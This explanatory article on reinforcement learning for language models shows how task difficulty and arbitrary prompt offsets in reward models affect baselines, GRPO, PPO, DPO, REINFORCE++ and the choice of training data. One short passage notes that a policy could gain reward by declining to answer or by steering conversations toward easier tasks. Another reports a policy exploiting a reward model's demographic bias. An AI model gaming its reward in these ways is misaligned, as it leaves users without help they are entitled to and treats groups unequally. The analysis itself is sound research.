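# How task difficulty distorts reward signals and preference data

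## What task difficulty is and how a reward becomes an update

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. They give it a task, such as a question or an instruction, let it answer, score the answer, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This training covers many thousands of tasks, which vary in difficulty. Almost any attempt at a one-digit sum earns full marks, while the same model may fail a competition problem nine times in ten. A score of 1 on the sum and a score of 0 on the competition problem therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the quality of the answers.

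Statisticians call a hidden factor like this a confound. It affects a measurement, and anyone who overlooks it mistakes its effect for the thing being measured. If a school ranked its teachers by exam marks when some taught beginners and others taught the advanced class, the level of the class would be a confound. Task difficulty confounds rewards in the same way. Whether it causes harm depends on how developers use the rewards.

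### The parts of the training loop

A prompt is the input to the model, such as a question, a request or a task. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). The model answers by sampling from this distribution, so it can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The success rate, p, is the probability that the current policy's answer to a given prompt passes the check.

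Scores come from two main sources, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) treat as two branches of one method in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. It usually gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most other requests have no such check, so people or AI systems judge which of several answers to the same prompt is better. A prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer is a preference pair, and a reward model learns from many such pairs to give any single answer a numerical score. In the version that OpenAI made standard, labellers typically rank between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Training on the reward model's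 scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Four quantities that share the name "difficulty"

Difficulty here means a low success rate for the current policy, which is the most direct measure for training, unless another measure is named. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimate the success rate by drawing K answers to the prompt and taking the fraction that are correct. They used 50 answers for small models and five for a larger, more expensive one. With five answers and a true rate of one half, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, so the same prompt could easily get two correct answers in one sample and four in another. The success rate also depends on what counts as success. A prompt with a 10% chance of a correct answer on a single attempt has a 41% chance of at least one correct answer in five. The rate also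 changes as the policy learns, so a prompt that was hard at the start of training may be easy by the end.

A rating, by contrast, is attached to the prompt and doesn't change when the policy does. It may be based on people's results, as in the roughly 4,000 school math competition problems used by Lugoloobi and colleagues, where each problem has a difficulty score between 0 and 1 based on how real students did. It may also come from a model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 rate each task from 1 to 10, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. Model ratings can be poor guides to difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the tasks of a graduate economics exam without solving them. They used the whole scale and identified the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success.

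Tasks that are hard for people are often hard for models too, but not always. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, grouped the items by how many of three human judgments were correct. As expected, Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, did worse on items where all three judgments were wrong (17.8% correct) than on items where all three were right (46.8%). But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items where all three were wrong. Models can also fail on items that are easy for people. On English word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more than 80% of people spotted "loll" and "illicit", while the models missed each word 98.3% of the time.

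More reasoning may widen the gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple predictor that takes a network's internal activations as input, to forecast whether the model would succeed before it began to answer. As they raised the reasoning effort of the model GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the probe's forecasts and the students' difficulty scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe's forecasts also became less accurate at high effort, so part of that fall may be due to probe error. Still, a method that uses human ratings to correct for difficulty will miscorrect some prompts, and perhaps more as models improve.

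The time a person needs is a third measure, common in the evaluation of AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that this nonprofit evaluator keeps up to date, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The underlying formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h the model's horizon and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has a predicted success rate of one third. The human times are rough. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which covers about 230 tasks, 80% of individual timed attempts lay within a factor of about three of the estimated true length. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions and a researcher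 had to guess, the factor was four. Models also fail now and then at very short tasks, where this formula predicts almost certain success, and those few failures can distort the estimates of h and β.

The last measure of difficulty is how close in quality the two answers in a preference pair are. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, builds this measure into its update. Wang and colleagues show that each pair's weight depends on the margin by which the policy already favours the preferred answer. Ignoring a constant factor, a pair with no margin gets a weight of 0.5, a pair the policy ranks correctly by three units gets about 0.05, and a pair it ranks wrongly by three units gets about 0.95. A pair can be hard in this sense even when the prompt is trivial, for example when both answers to a simple sum are correct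 and differ only in tone.

### From reward to update

Suppose that prompts arrive from a fixed distribution, and let θ stand for the policy's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network. Training tries to increase the expected reward

J(θ) = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) ]

where R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x and E_x averages over prompts. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. Only π depends on θ, so

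∇J = E_x [ Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) ].

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, turns it into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

∇J = E_x,y [ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

Sampling can estimate an average. We draw a prompt and an answer, find the direction ∇log π(y | x) that makes this answer more likely, and move the parameters along it in proportion to the reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this rule as REINFORCE, for networks far smaller than a language model. The rule extends easily to language models. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that the model emits one by one), so a single reward multiplies the gradient for every token.

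In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) interprets the rule as it stands to mean that a positive return makes the sampled behaviour more likely and a negative return makes it less likely. If a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer therefore produces no update. This looks wasteful, so the usual remedy is to subtract a reference value b(x), called the baseline, from the reward. The difference, R(x, y) − b(x), is the advantage, and its sign determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely.

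Subtracting a baseline might seem to change what the policy learns. On average it changes nothing, provided that b does not depend on the sampled answer. The contribution of the baseline to the expected update on prompt x is

Σ_y π(y | x) b(x) ∇log π(y | x) = b(x) Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the first step, b(x) can move outside the sum only because it does not depend on the sampled answer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that depends on the answer biases the gradient and can lead the policy to a worse end point.

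A baseline may use anything that doesn't depend on the answer being evaluated, including the correct solution and other answers to the same prompt with their rewards. It may not use that answer's own reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm, samples a group of G answers per prompt and subtracts their mean reward. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule, because the mean includes each answer's own reward. The violation is harmless because it only rescales the update. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *LE CRITIQUE* that the resulting advantage equals the one from subtracting the mean reward of the other answers, multiplied by (G − 1)/G, so with groups of eight, each update is seven eighths as large.

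### An easy prompt and a hard one

Take an easy prompt with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic small, let each prompt have a single parameter s, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and let answers be simply correct or wrong. Williams works out this case: ∇log π is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. Multiplying by the raw reward, or by the reward minus the prompt's own mean p, gives these updates to s:

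| Prompt | Answer | Probability | Raw reward | Update from raw reward | Advantage | Update from advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | correct | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Easy | wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hard | correct | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hard | wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

Every nonzero update is positive, meaning it makes a correct answer more likely. Raw rewards train the policy equally on the two prompts, even though in ten typical answers to each, the verifier gives nine points on the easy prompt and one on the hard prompt. The easy prompt produces nine steps of 0.10 and the hard prompt one step of 0.90, so both total 0.90. Subtracting the mean leaves both totals at 0.90, but nearly all of the signal then comes from the rare outcome, which is a failure on the easy prompt and a success on the hard one.

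Subtracting the mean reward also changes the spread of the updates, and can increase it. With raw rewards, the standard deviation of a single update is 0.03 on the easy prompt and 0.27 on the hard one. With the mean subtracted, it is 0.24 on both, so updates on the easy prompt become noisier. This conflicts with the common claim, made for example in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), that the expected reward is the baseline with the least variance. Williams had already reported that the best baseline is a different quantity, which is harder to estimate and had given only a slight gain in simulations. In the toy case it is 1 − p, whereas the mean is p. In general, it is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of each answer's ∇log π. It is close to the mean if that length has little to do with whether the answer is correct, which is more plausible for long answers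 than in the two-outcome toy case. *BASIS* (2026) qualifies the claim, calling the mean optimal "under suitable conditions".

Subtracting the mean reward is useful when rewards have an arbitrary offset. If the verifier gives 6 for a correct answer and 5 for a wrong one, the average update is still 0.09, but on the easy prompt the standard deviation of the update rises to 1.53. The error of the average then falls to the size of the signal only after about 290 sampled answers. Subtracting the mean returns the standard deviation to 0.24, so about seven answers are enough.

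### Why difficulty alone does not mislead

The same reasoning applies whenever difficulty shifts every reward on a prompt by the same amount. Suppose we add c(x) to every reward on prompt x, where c(x) is large for easy prompts and small for hard ones. The objective J rises by the average of c(x) over prompts. If the policy does not affect which prompts arrive, that average does not depend on θ, so the gradient does not change. Williams explicitly assumes that the environment draws inputs independently from a stationary distribution. Under this assumption, and with unlimited samples, the noise averages out and the policy moves in the direction that raises its expected reward.

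Difficulty still affects how fast the policy learns. In the toy case the average update is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a prompt solved half the time, 0.09 for the two prompts in the table and about 0.001 for a prompt solved once in a thousand attempts. This is the correct gradient for the goal of a high average success rate, though someone who cares most about the hardest prompts may object to that goal.

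In practice nobody knows p, so the baseline needs an estimate of it. Group methods such as GRPO estimate p from several answers to the same prompt, which Venkatraman and colleagues explicitly describe as estimating the prompt's difficulty. The estimate is coarse. At p = 0.5, doubling the number of answers from 8 to 16 lowers the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13, and within a fixed budget it halves the number of different prompts in the batch.

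The older approach trains a second network, called the value function or critic, to predict the reward. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the dominant algorithm for training on human preferences, uses this approach. The critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs one number, and it learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards that follow. It makes a new prediction after every token, so the baseline can change during an answer, whereas a group mean gives the whole answer one baseline. PPO uses these predictions to compute advantages, and it clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step.

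If the advantage is the full reward minus the critic's prediction, a badly trained critic adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it, by the proof above. PPO often mixes later predictions into the advantage as well, and then the critic's errors can bias the update. The critic is also a second network that takes memory and engineering effort, which helps explain why developers moved to group methods. Venkatraman and colleagues compared a critic with the group mean on models with four billion parameters. The critic did better on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, but it did worse on Sudoku until they gave it the solved grid as input.

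### Four ways in which difficulty can still do harm

In practice, training samples only a few answers per prompt, which makes the updates noisy. Because all prompts share one set of parameters, a noisy update on one prompt also disturbs the answers to others. This noise does not always average out. Williams describes a simple learner whose expected update always favours the better of two actions, but which still has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

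The proof covers subtraction but not rescaling. An algorithm changes how much each prompt counts when it multiplies advantages by a factor that differs between prompts. GRPO does this by dividing advantages by the spread of rewards within each group.

Data selection can favour easy prompts before any gradient is computed. Wang and colleagues describe a method that samples several answers per prompt from a fixed model and trains only on the correct ones. If it sampled ten answers to each prompt in the table, it would typically keep nine training examples from the easy prompt and one from the hard prompt.

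Finally, the policy may be able to avoid or change a task's difficulty, for example by declining to answer or by steering a conversation towards an easier task. If its behaviour influences which prompts come next, the average of c(x) depends on θ after all, and training rewards the policy both for answering well and for reaching easy prompts.

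## Arbitrary offsets in reward model scores, and averages taken over a whole batch

Adding the same amount to every reward on a prompt leaves the average update unchanged, as does subtracting a baseline. Reward model scores include such an amount, a prompt offset shared by all answers to the same prompt. The offset may reflect difficulty, if answers to hard prompts tend to score low. But the usual way of training a reward model doesn't determine the offset, so it may reflect something unrelated to difficulty.

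### Why preference pairs cannot fix the offset

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This means minimizing the loss

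L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Now add any function δ(x) of the prompt to all scores:

[ r(x, y⁺) + δ(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + δ(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Adding the same offset δ(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt x doesn't change the loss for any pair of those answers. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that 73% of people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an offset. They note that the loss for rankings of more than two answers is also unchanged. They warn against comparing scores across prompts, because a suitable δ can reverse the order of any two answers to different prompts without changing the loss.

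Collecting more preference pairs doesn't fix the offset, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt and the offset cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference label can't show whether both answers are good, both are bad, or only one is good. The paper's remedy is to record how much better the preferred answer is. This improves training, but the recorded gap is still a difference within one prompt, so the offset cancels again. Only rating each answer on a scale common to all prompts could fix the offset.

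A trained reward model still gives every prompt some definite offset. Since the loss doesn't determine this offset, it must come from the network's starting state and from how the network generalizes across prompts. The offset may track difficulty on some sets of prompts, but nothing in the training requires it to.

### Which algorithms respond to the offset

Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if two equivalent reward functions, applied to the same prompts and answers, always produce identical policy updates. They prove that DPO is invariant and that PPO is not, "given the same initialization of V", where V is the critic.

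The condition about V explains the result. In the simplest case, PPO's advantage is r(x, y) − V(x). If we add δ(x) to the reward and start from the same critic, every advantage on prompt x shifts by δ(x). If we also add δ(x) to the critic's predictions, the advantages return to their old values. So the offset affects PPO only until the critic learns it. That may take a while when each prompt comes up only once or twice, because the critic then has to infer the offset from other prompts.

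Until then, the offset adds noise, and it can also bias the update. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how PPO mixes the critic's later predictions into the advantage. In the proof by Wu and colleagues, the shift in a token's advantage is multiplied by λ for each token that follows, provided PPO doesn't discount later rewards. With λ = 0.95, a token 50 places before the end receives only about 8% of the offset. The shift depends on how soon the answer ends, which the policy controls, so the baseline proof no longer applies. A positive offset that the critic hasn't learned pushes the policy towards short answers, and a negative one towards long answers. With λ = 1, the shift is the same for every token and this bias disappears.

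The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, P3O (Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization), has no critic. It samples two answers to each prompt and, before clipping, uses the update

½ [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] · [ ∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x) ].

Any offset cancels in the first bracket. We get the same update if we sample a group of two answers and use each answer's reward as the baseline for the other. Larger groups also remove the offset when each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean.

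Wu and colleagues trained models of up to six billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to answer users' questions. In question answering, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons, and P3O's answers to the untrained starting model's in 69.3%. AI judges are known to favor long answers, but that can't explain P3O's lead over PPO, because P3O's answers averaged 80 tokens and PPO's 109. Careless tuning of PPO can't explain it either, because Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate that suited PPO and reused it for P3O. But P3O also lacks a critic, treats each answer as a single action and clips differently from PPO, and no experiment varied the offset alone. A direct test would add one random number to all the scores on each prompt and check whether PPO gets worse while P3O stays the same.

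### Identical answers with different scores

The theory allows arbitrary offsets, but it doesn't show that real reward models have large ones. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured them for Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic word ("black" or "white", "female" or "male") and kept the pairs in which this word should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The analysis covered only answers without demographic words, so the answer text was identical under both versions.

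The same answer scored 0.243 points higher on average under the "white" prompt than under the "black" one, and 0.236 points higher under the "male" prompt than under the "female" one. The "white" prompt gave the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons and the "male" prompt in 73.8%. These shifts are modest, since a gap of 0.24 between two answers to the same prompt corresponds to a prediction that 56% of people would prefer the higher-scoring one. The task and the answer were the same in both cases, so a lower average score here does not mean that the prompt was harder.

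Only part of the shift is a constant offset. Under the "white" prompt, answers written for that prompt gained 0.331 points, while answers written for the "black" prompt gained only 0.153. Demir and colleagues split this into a constant preference of about 0.24 and a bonus of about 0.09 that each answer receives under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. Subtracting the mean score of a prompt's answers removes the constant preference but not the bonus, which raises some of those answers more than others. After ordinary GRPO training, the policy wrote answers for a demographic group that the reward model favoured only under that group's prompt.

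This makes it hard to train a policy to treat both groups equally. The difference between the two prompts' average scores includes the offset, so penalizing that difference would penalize the offset too. Demir and colleagues therefore swapped the demographic words in the answers to one prompt and scored them under the other prompt, alongside the answers written for it, so that the offset cancels. Of the five training methods they compared, a panel of AI judges rated this one highest for equal treatment, although the policy was still more biased than before reinforcement learning.

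### One baseline for the whole batch

Offsets and difficulty matter more when an algorithm uses the same baseline for many prompts. The simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch, and the teaching code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, part of an online textbook, starts with it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, built an algorithm on the same idea. It can work with a single answer per prompt, and computes the advantage as

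A_norm = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε)

where A is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A batch typically holds 1,024 answers or more. With one answer each, it covers 1,024 different prompts, whereas groups of four would cover only 256.

*BASIS* notes a drawback of a shared average, which is that it may be far from the value of any particular prompt. If half the prompts in a batch are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1), rewards of 1 and 0 give a batch mean of 0.5. The advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are as follows.

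| Prompt | Answer | Probability | Reward minus batch mean | Reward minus prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | correct | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Easy | wrong | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Hard | correct | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Hard | wrong | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With the batch mean, answers to the easy prompt have an average advantage of +0.4 and answers to the hard prompt −0.4. It is tempting to conclude that this method penalizes hard prompts. But the policy can only move probability between answers to the same prompt, so by the baseline proof the shared mean doesn't change the expected update. In the one-parameter example, the hard prompt's ∇log π is 0.9 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, which gives

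0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.5) × (−0.1) = 0.09.

This is the same value as before, and the easy prompt also gives this value. Dividing by the batch standard deviation, 0.5 here, doubles both updates, so it favours neither prompt. (Each answer's own reward affects the batch mean and standard deviation, but the effect is tiny in a batch of 1,024.) The expected first step therefore keeps its direction, and any harm must come from small samples, clipping or repeated updates.

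### Small samples, clipping and repeated updates

With small samples, the shared mean can make the updates noisier. If the length of ∇log π has little to do with whether an answer is correct, the noise depends mainly on the average squared advantage, which is

v + (m − b)²

where v is the variance of the rewards on the prompt, m their mean and b the baseline. In the example, v is 0.09 for both prompts. The prompt's own mean gives 0.09 and the batch mean gives 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so training needs about 2.8 times as many answers for the same precision. In the one-parameter example, however, ∇log π is much longer for the rare outcome, and there the batch mean is actually better. It gives an update with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the prompt's own mean.

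A shared mean can require far more answers when rewards are graded. If the average reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and rewards for the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05, a shared mean requires about 37 times as many answers as a per-prompt mean. Reward model offsets can make this ratio arbitrarily large, because nothing limits their size.

Offsets can also give individual answers an advantage with the wrong sign. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline between the two always gives correct answers a positive advantage and wrong answers a negative one. But suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 6 and 5, and two answers to another prompt 0 and −1. The batch mean is 2.5, so the worse answer to the first prompt gets an advantage of +2.5 and the better answer to the second gets −2.5. These errors cancel over many samples, but when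 training draws only one answer per prompt, it may well make a poor answer more likely and a good one less likely.

REINFORCE++ keeps PPO's clipping, which can prevent the errors from cancelling. Clipping has no effect at the first step on a batch, because no probability has changed yet, but developers often take several steps. With a typical limit of 20%, an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the policy sampled it, and an answer with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

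Now suppose that after a few steps the success rate on the hard prompt has risen from 0.10 to 0.13. The correct answer is now 30% more likely than before, so clipping removes its contribution to the update. Without clipping, the expected update would be 0.113 with either baseline. With clipping, only wrong answers contribute, and the expected update is 0.057 with the batch mean but 0.011 with the prompt's own mean. The batch mean therefore helps the hard prompt in this case. This benefit may not carry over to a real policy, which has countless possible wrong answers, because making one less likely may mostly make others more likely.

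Repeated steps on the same answers also repeat the same sampling error, which fresh answers would average out. Splitting a large batch into several updates causes a related problem even in a single pass, because the later updates use answers from an outdated policy. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, performance fell when a batch of 8,192 answers was split into more than two updates. That experiment didn't vary the baseline, so it doesn't show whether a shared mean makes the problem worse.

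### The opposite worry, and a compromise

Hu and colleagues worry more about statistics computed separately for each prompt. They think GRPO rewards an answer for beating other answers to the same prompt rather than for being good overall. They fear the policy will overfit simple prompts, where it easily produces a range of rewards, and fail to improve on complex ones.

The baseline proof also weakens this argument, because how an answer compares with answers to other prompts has no effect on the expected update. Hu and colleagues' proof of bias depends mainly on GRPO's other step, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the group mean only rescales the expected update by (G − 1)/G, which is harmless.

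Their second variant subtracts the group mean from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. In the example, the batch standard deviation after the subtraction is 0.3. A correct answer to the hard prompt gets 0.9/0.3 = +3 and a wrong one gets −0.33, and the average advantage on each prompt is zero. Subtracting the group mean removes offsets and differences in difficulty, and dividing by the batch standard deviation scales all prompts by the same factor. (GRPO would give the same numbers for these two prompts, since both have a standard deviation of 0.3, but the two methods would differ on a prompt with p = 0.5.) Hu and colleagues recommend this variant for tasks in which a model calls tools over several turns, where many attempts fail outright and can destabilize training.

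### What the comparisons found

Hu and colleagues compared both variants with GRPO on several tasks. All figures in the table are scores or percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (Arena-Hard), one answer per prompt against GRPO's four | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| AIME 2025, after training on 30 problems from AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, average | 62.1 | 55.7 |
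| AIME 2024, after training on the MATH dataset | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| MATH-500, after the same training | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, five competitions (two-step variant) | 24.1 | 22.6 |

The chat result matters most for offsets, because that experiment used a Bradley–Terry reward model and one baseline for the whole batch. If offsets did serious damage, REINFORCE++ should have lost clearly, but it tied with GRPO and beat RLOO (44.6), which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers to the prompt without dividing by anything. Either the offsets were small on these prompts or the greater variety of prompts made up for them.

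The logic puzzles get harder with each added character, so their results are relevant to task difficulty. GRPO kept up with REINFORCE++ on puzzles with two or three characters, but REINFORCE++ did better on all those with four or more. This is the reverse of what we'd expect if a shared baseline held back learning on hard prompts. But it doesn't show that the shared mean helped, because the two methods also differ in the standard deviation they use. In the tool experiment, about 70% of the two-step variant's gain over GRPO came from one of the five competitions, and the variant also used a different penalty for drifting from the starting model.

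In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated these choices more carefully. They trained models with four and eight billion parameters on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems at different levels of difficulty, using batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. With rewards of 0 and 1, group statistics gave more stable training and higher final accuracy than batch statistics at both model sizes. Batch statistics sometimes led to a collapse in performance. The paper shows smoothed accuracy curves but no table of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to determine.

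When Liu and colleagues changed the rewards to −1 and 1, batch statistics worked well again. They attribute this to the reward scale's effect on the standard deviation, but standardized advantages are the same on both scales. Suppose 90% of the answers in a batch are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a wrong answer's advantage is −0.9/0.3 = −3. With rewards of −1 and 1, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the advantage is −1.8/0.6 = −3. The recovery must have another cause, perhaps chance variation between runs or a detail of the software, which makes the earlier collapse weaker evidence against batch statistics.

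In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the batch mean but stopped dividing by the batch standard deviation. Training on easy problems became more stable and accuracy rose, while the change made little difference on hard problems. As a policy learns to solve easy problems, nearly all rewards become equal and the standard deviation shrinks. Once 99% of answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a single wrong answer gets an advantage of about −10. These results suggest that the division caused the instability and that the shared mean contributed little. However, prompts within the easy set probably had similar success rates, so the experiment was a weak test of whether a shared mean causes problems.

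Liu and colleagues also found that using the group mean with the batch standard deviation worked better than using it with the group standard deviation, which supports the two-step variant. Hu and colleagues cite this as third-party validation, but their first author, Jian Hu, also co-authored the study by Liu and colleagues. Magistral's developers found no significant difference between scaling within a group, scaling within part of a batch, and no scaling. They tested all three within GRPO, which subtracts the group mean regardless of the scaling.

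The clearest sign of harm from a shared mean comes from document search. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes training a language model to rewrite queries and documents so that a search system matches them better. Advantages computed with batch statistics mostly reflected the difficulty of the query, and training had almost no effect. For one type of search system, the trained model did worse than a standard model without this training. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation worked best. Some queries are easy to match however the model rewrites them, so scores may vary much more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt, and a shared mean adds the most noise in that case. Subtracting each prompt's own mean is the natural remedy in a policy update, but it can do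 harm when developers apply it before choosing training data from a pool of many prompts.

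## Choosing training responses from a pool of many prompts

Developers often generate far more answers than they need and train only on the best. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two ways to choose them. One keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The other ranks the answers to all prompts together and keeps the top ones. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the top five overall include two answers to one prompt and none to another.

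The prompt offset can't affect the first method, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. In the second method, it partly determines how many answers each prompt supplies. Suppose a reward model scores five answers to an easy prompt that asks for a packing list and five to a hard prompt that asks for a mathematical proof.

| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Scores minus mean |
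|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (packing list) | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 6 | +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 |
| Hard (proof) | 5, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | +3, 0, 0, −1, −2 |

Keeping the top 30% means keeping three of the ten answers. By raw score, all three are packing lists. The third is a mediocre list that scored 6, and it displaces the best proof, which scored 5. If we subtract each prompt's mean score before ranking, the best proof ranks first and the mediocre list is no longer selected.

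The subtraction may or may not improve the kept answers. If people would give the proof 4 out of 4 and the list 2, it raises the average rating of the kept answers by 0.67. If the proof is flawed and deserves only 1, it lowers the average by 0.33. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside ratings can show which is more common.

### Removing the prompt means from finished reward models

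In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make this comparison with human ratings. Their measure is the average rating of the kept answers,

U = (1/K) Σ u_i

where K is the number of answers kept, u_i is the rating of answer i, and the sum runs over the kept answers. The main pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one annotator rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. It had 378 prompts with four answers each, so keeping 30% meant keeping 454 of 1,512 answers. A random choice would average 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The raw scores of six reward models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, gave between 3.20 and 3.33.

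Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then had two small language models write 12 more answers to each prompt, and subtracted the mean score of these reference answers from the scores of the original four. The subtraction can't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but the average rating of the kept set still fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of kept set replaced | Average rating of answers removed | Average rating of answers added | Change in U |
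|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preference pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | preference pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | preference pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

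The change in U is the share replaced times the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

The two largest losses are surprising, because those models learned from preference pairs, which don't constrain the offset. Their offsets were still informative on this pool. Across prompts, the models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so most of this information seems to come from the answer and its prompt together.

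A kept set can fall short of the best possible one because the places go to the wrong prompts, or because the model ranks answers to the same prompt in the wrong order. To separate the two, the study computed the best average that any distribution of the 454 places could reach if each prompt's answers had to be taken in the model's order. Poor distribution accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 points of the shortfall and poor ordering for only 0.035 to 0.055. Subtraction doesn't change the order of answers within a prompt, so all the harm it does comes from worse distribution. For the first model in the table, subtraction raised the shortfall due to poor distribution from 0.425 to 0.758.

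This split probably understates the ordering problem. The ideal distribution uses the human ratings, so it can avoid prompts whose answers the model has ordered badly. It can also benefit from chance errors in the ratings, since only one person rated each answer.

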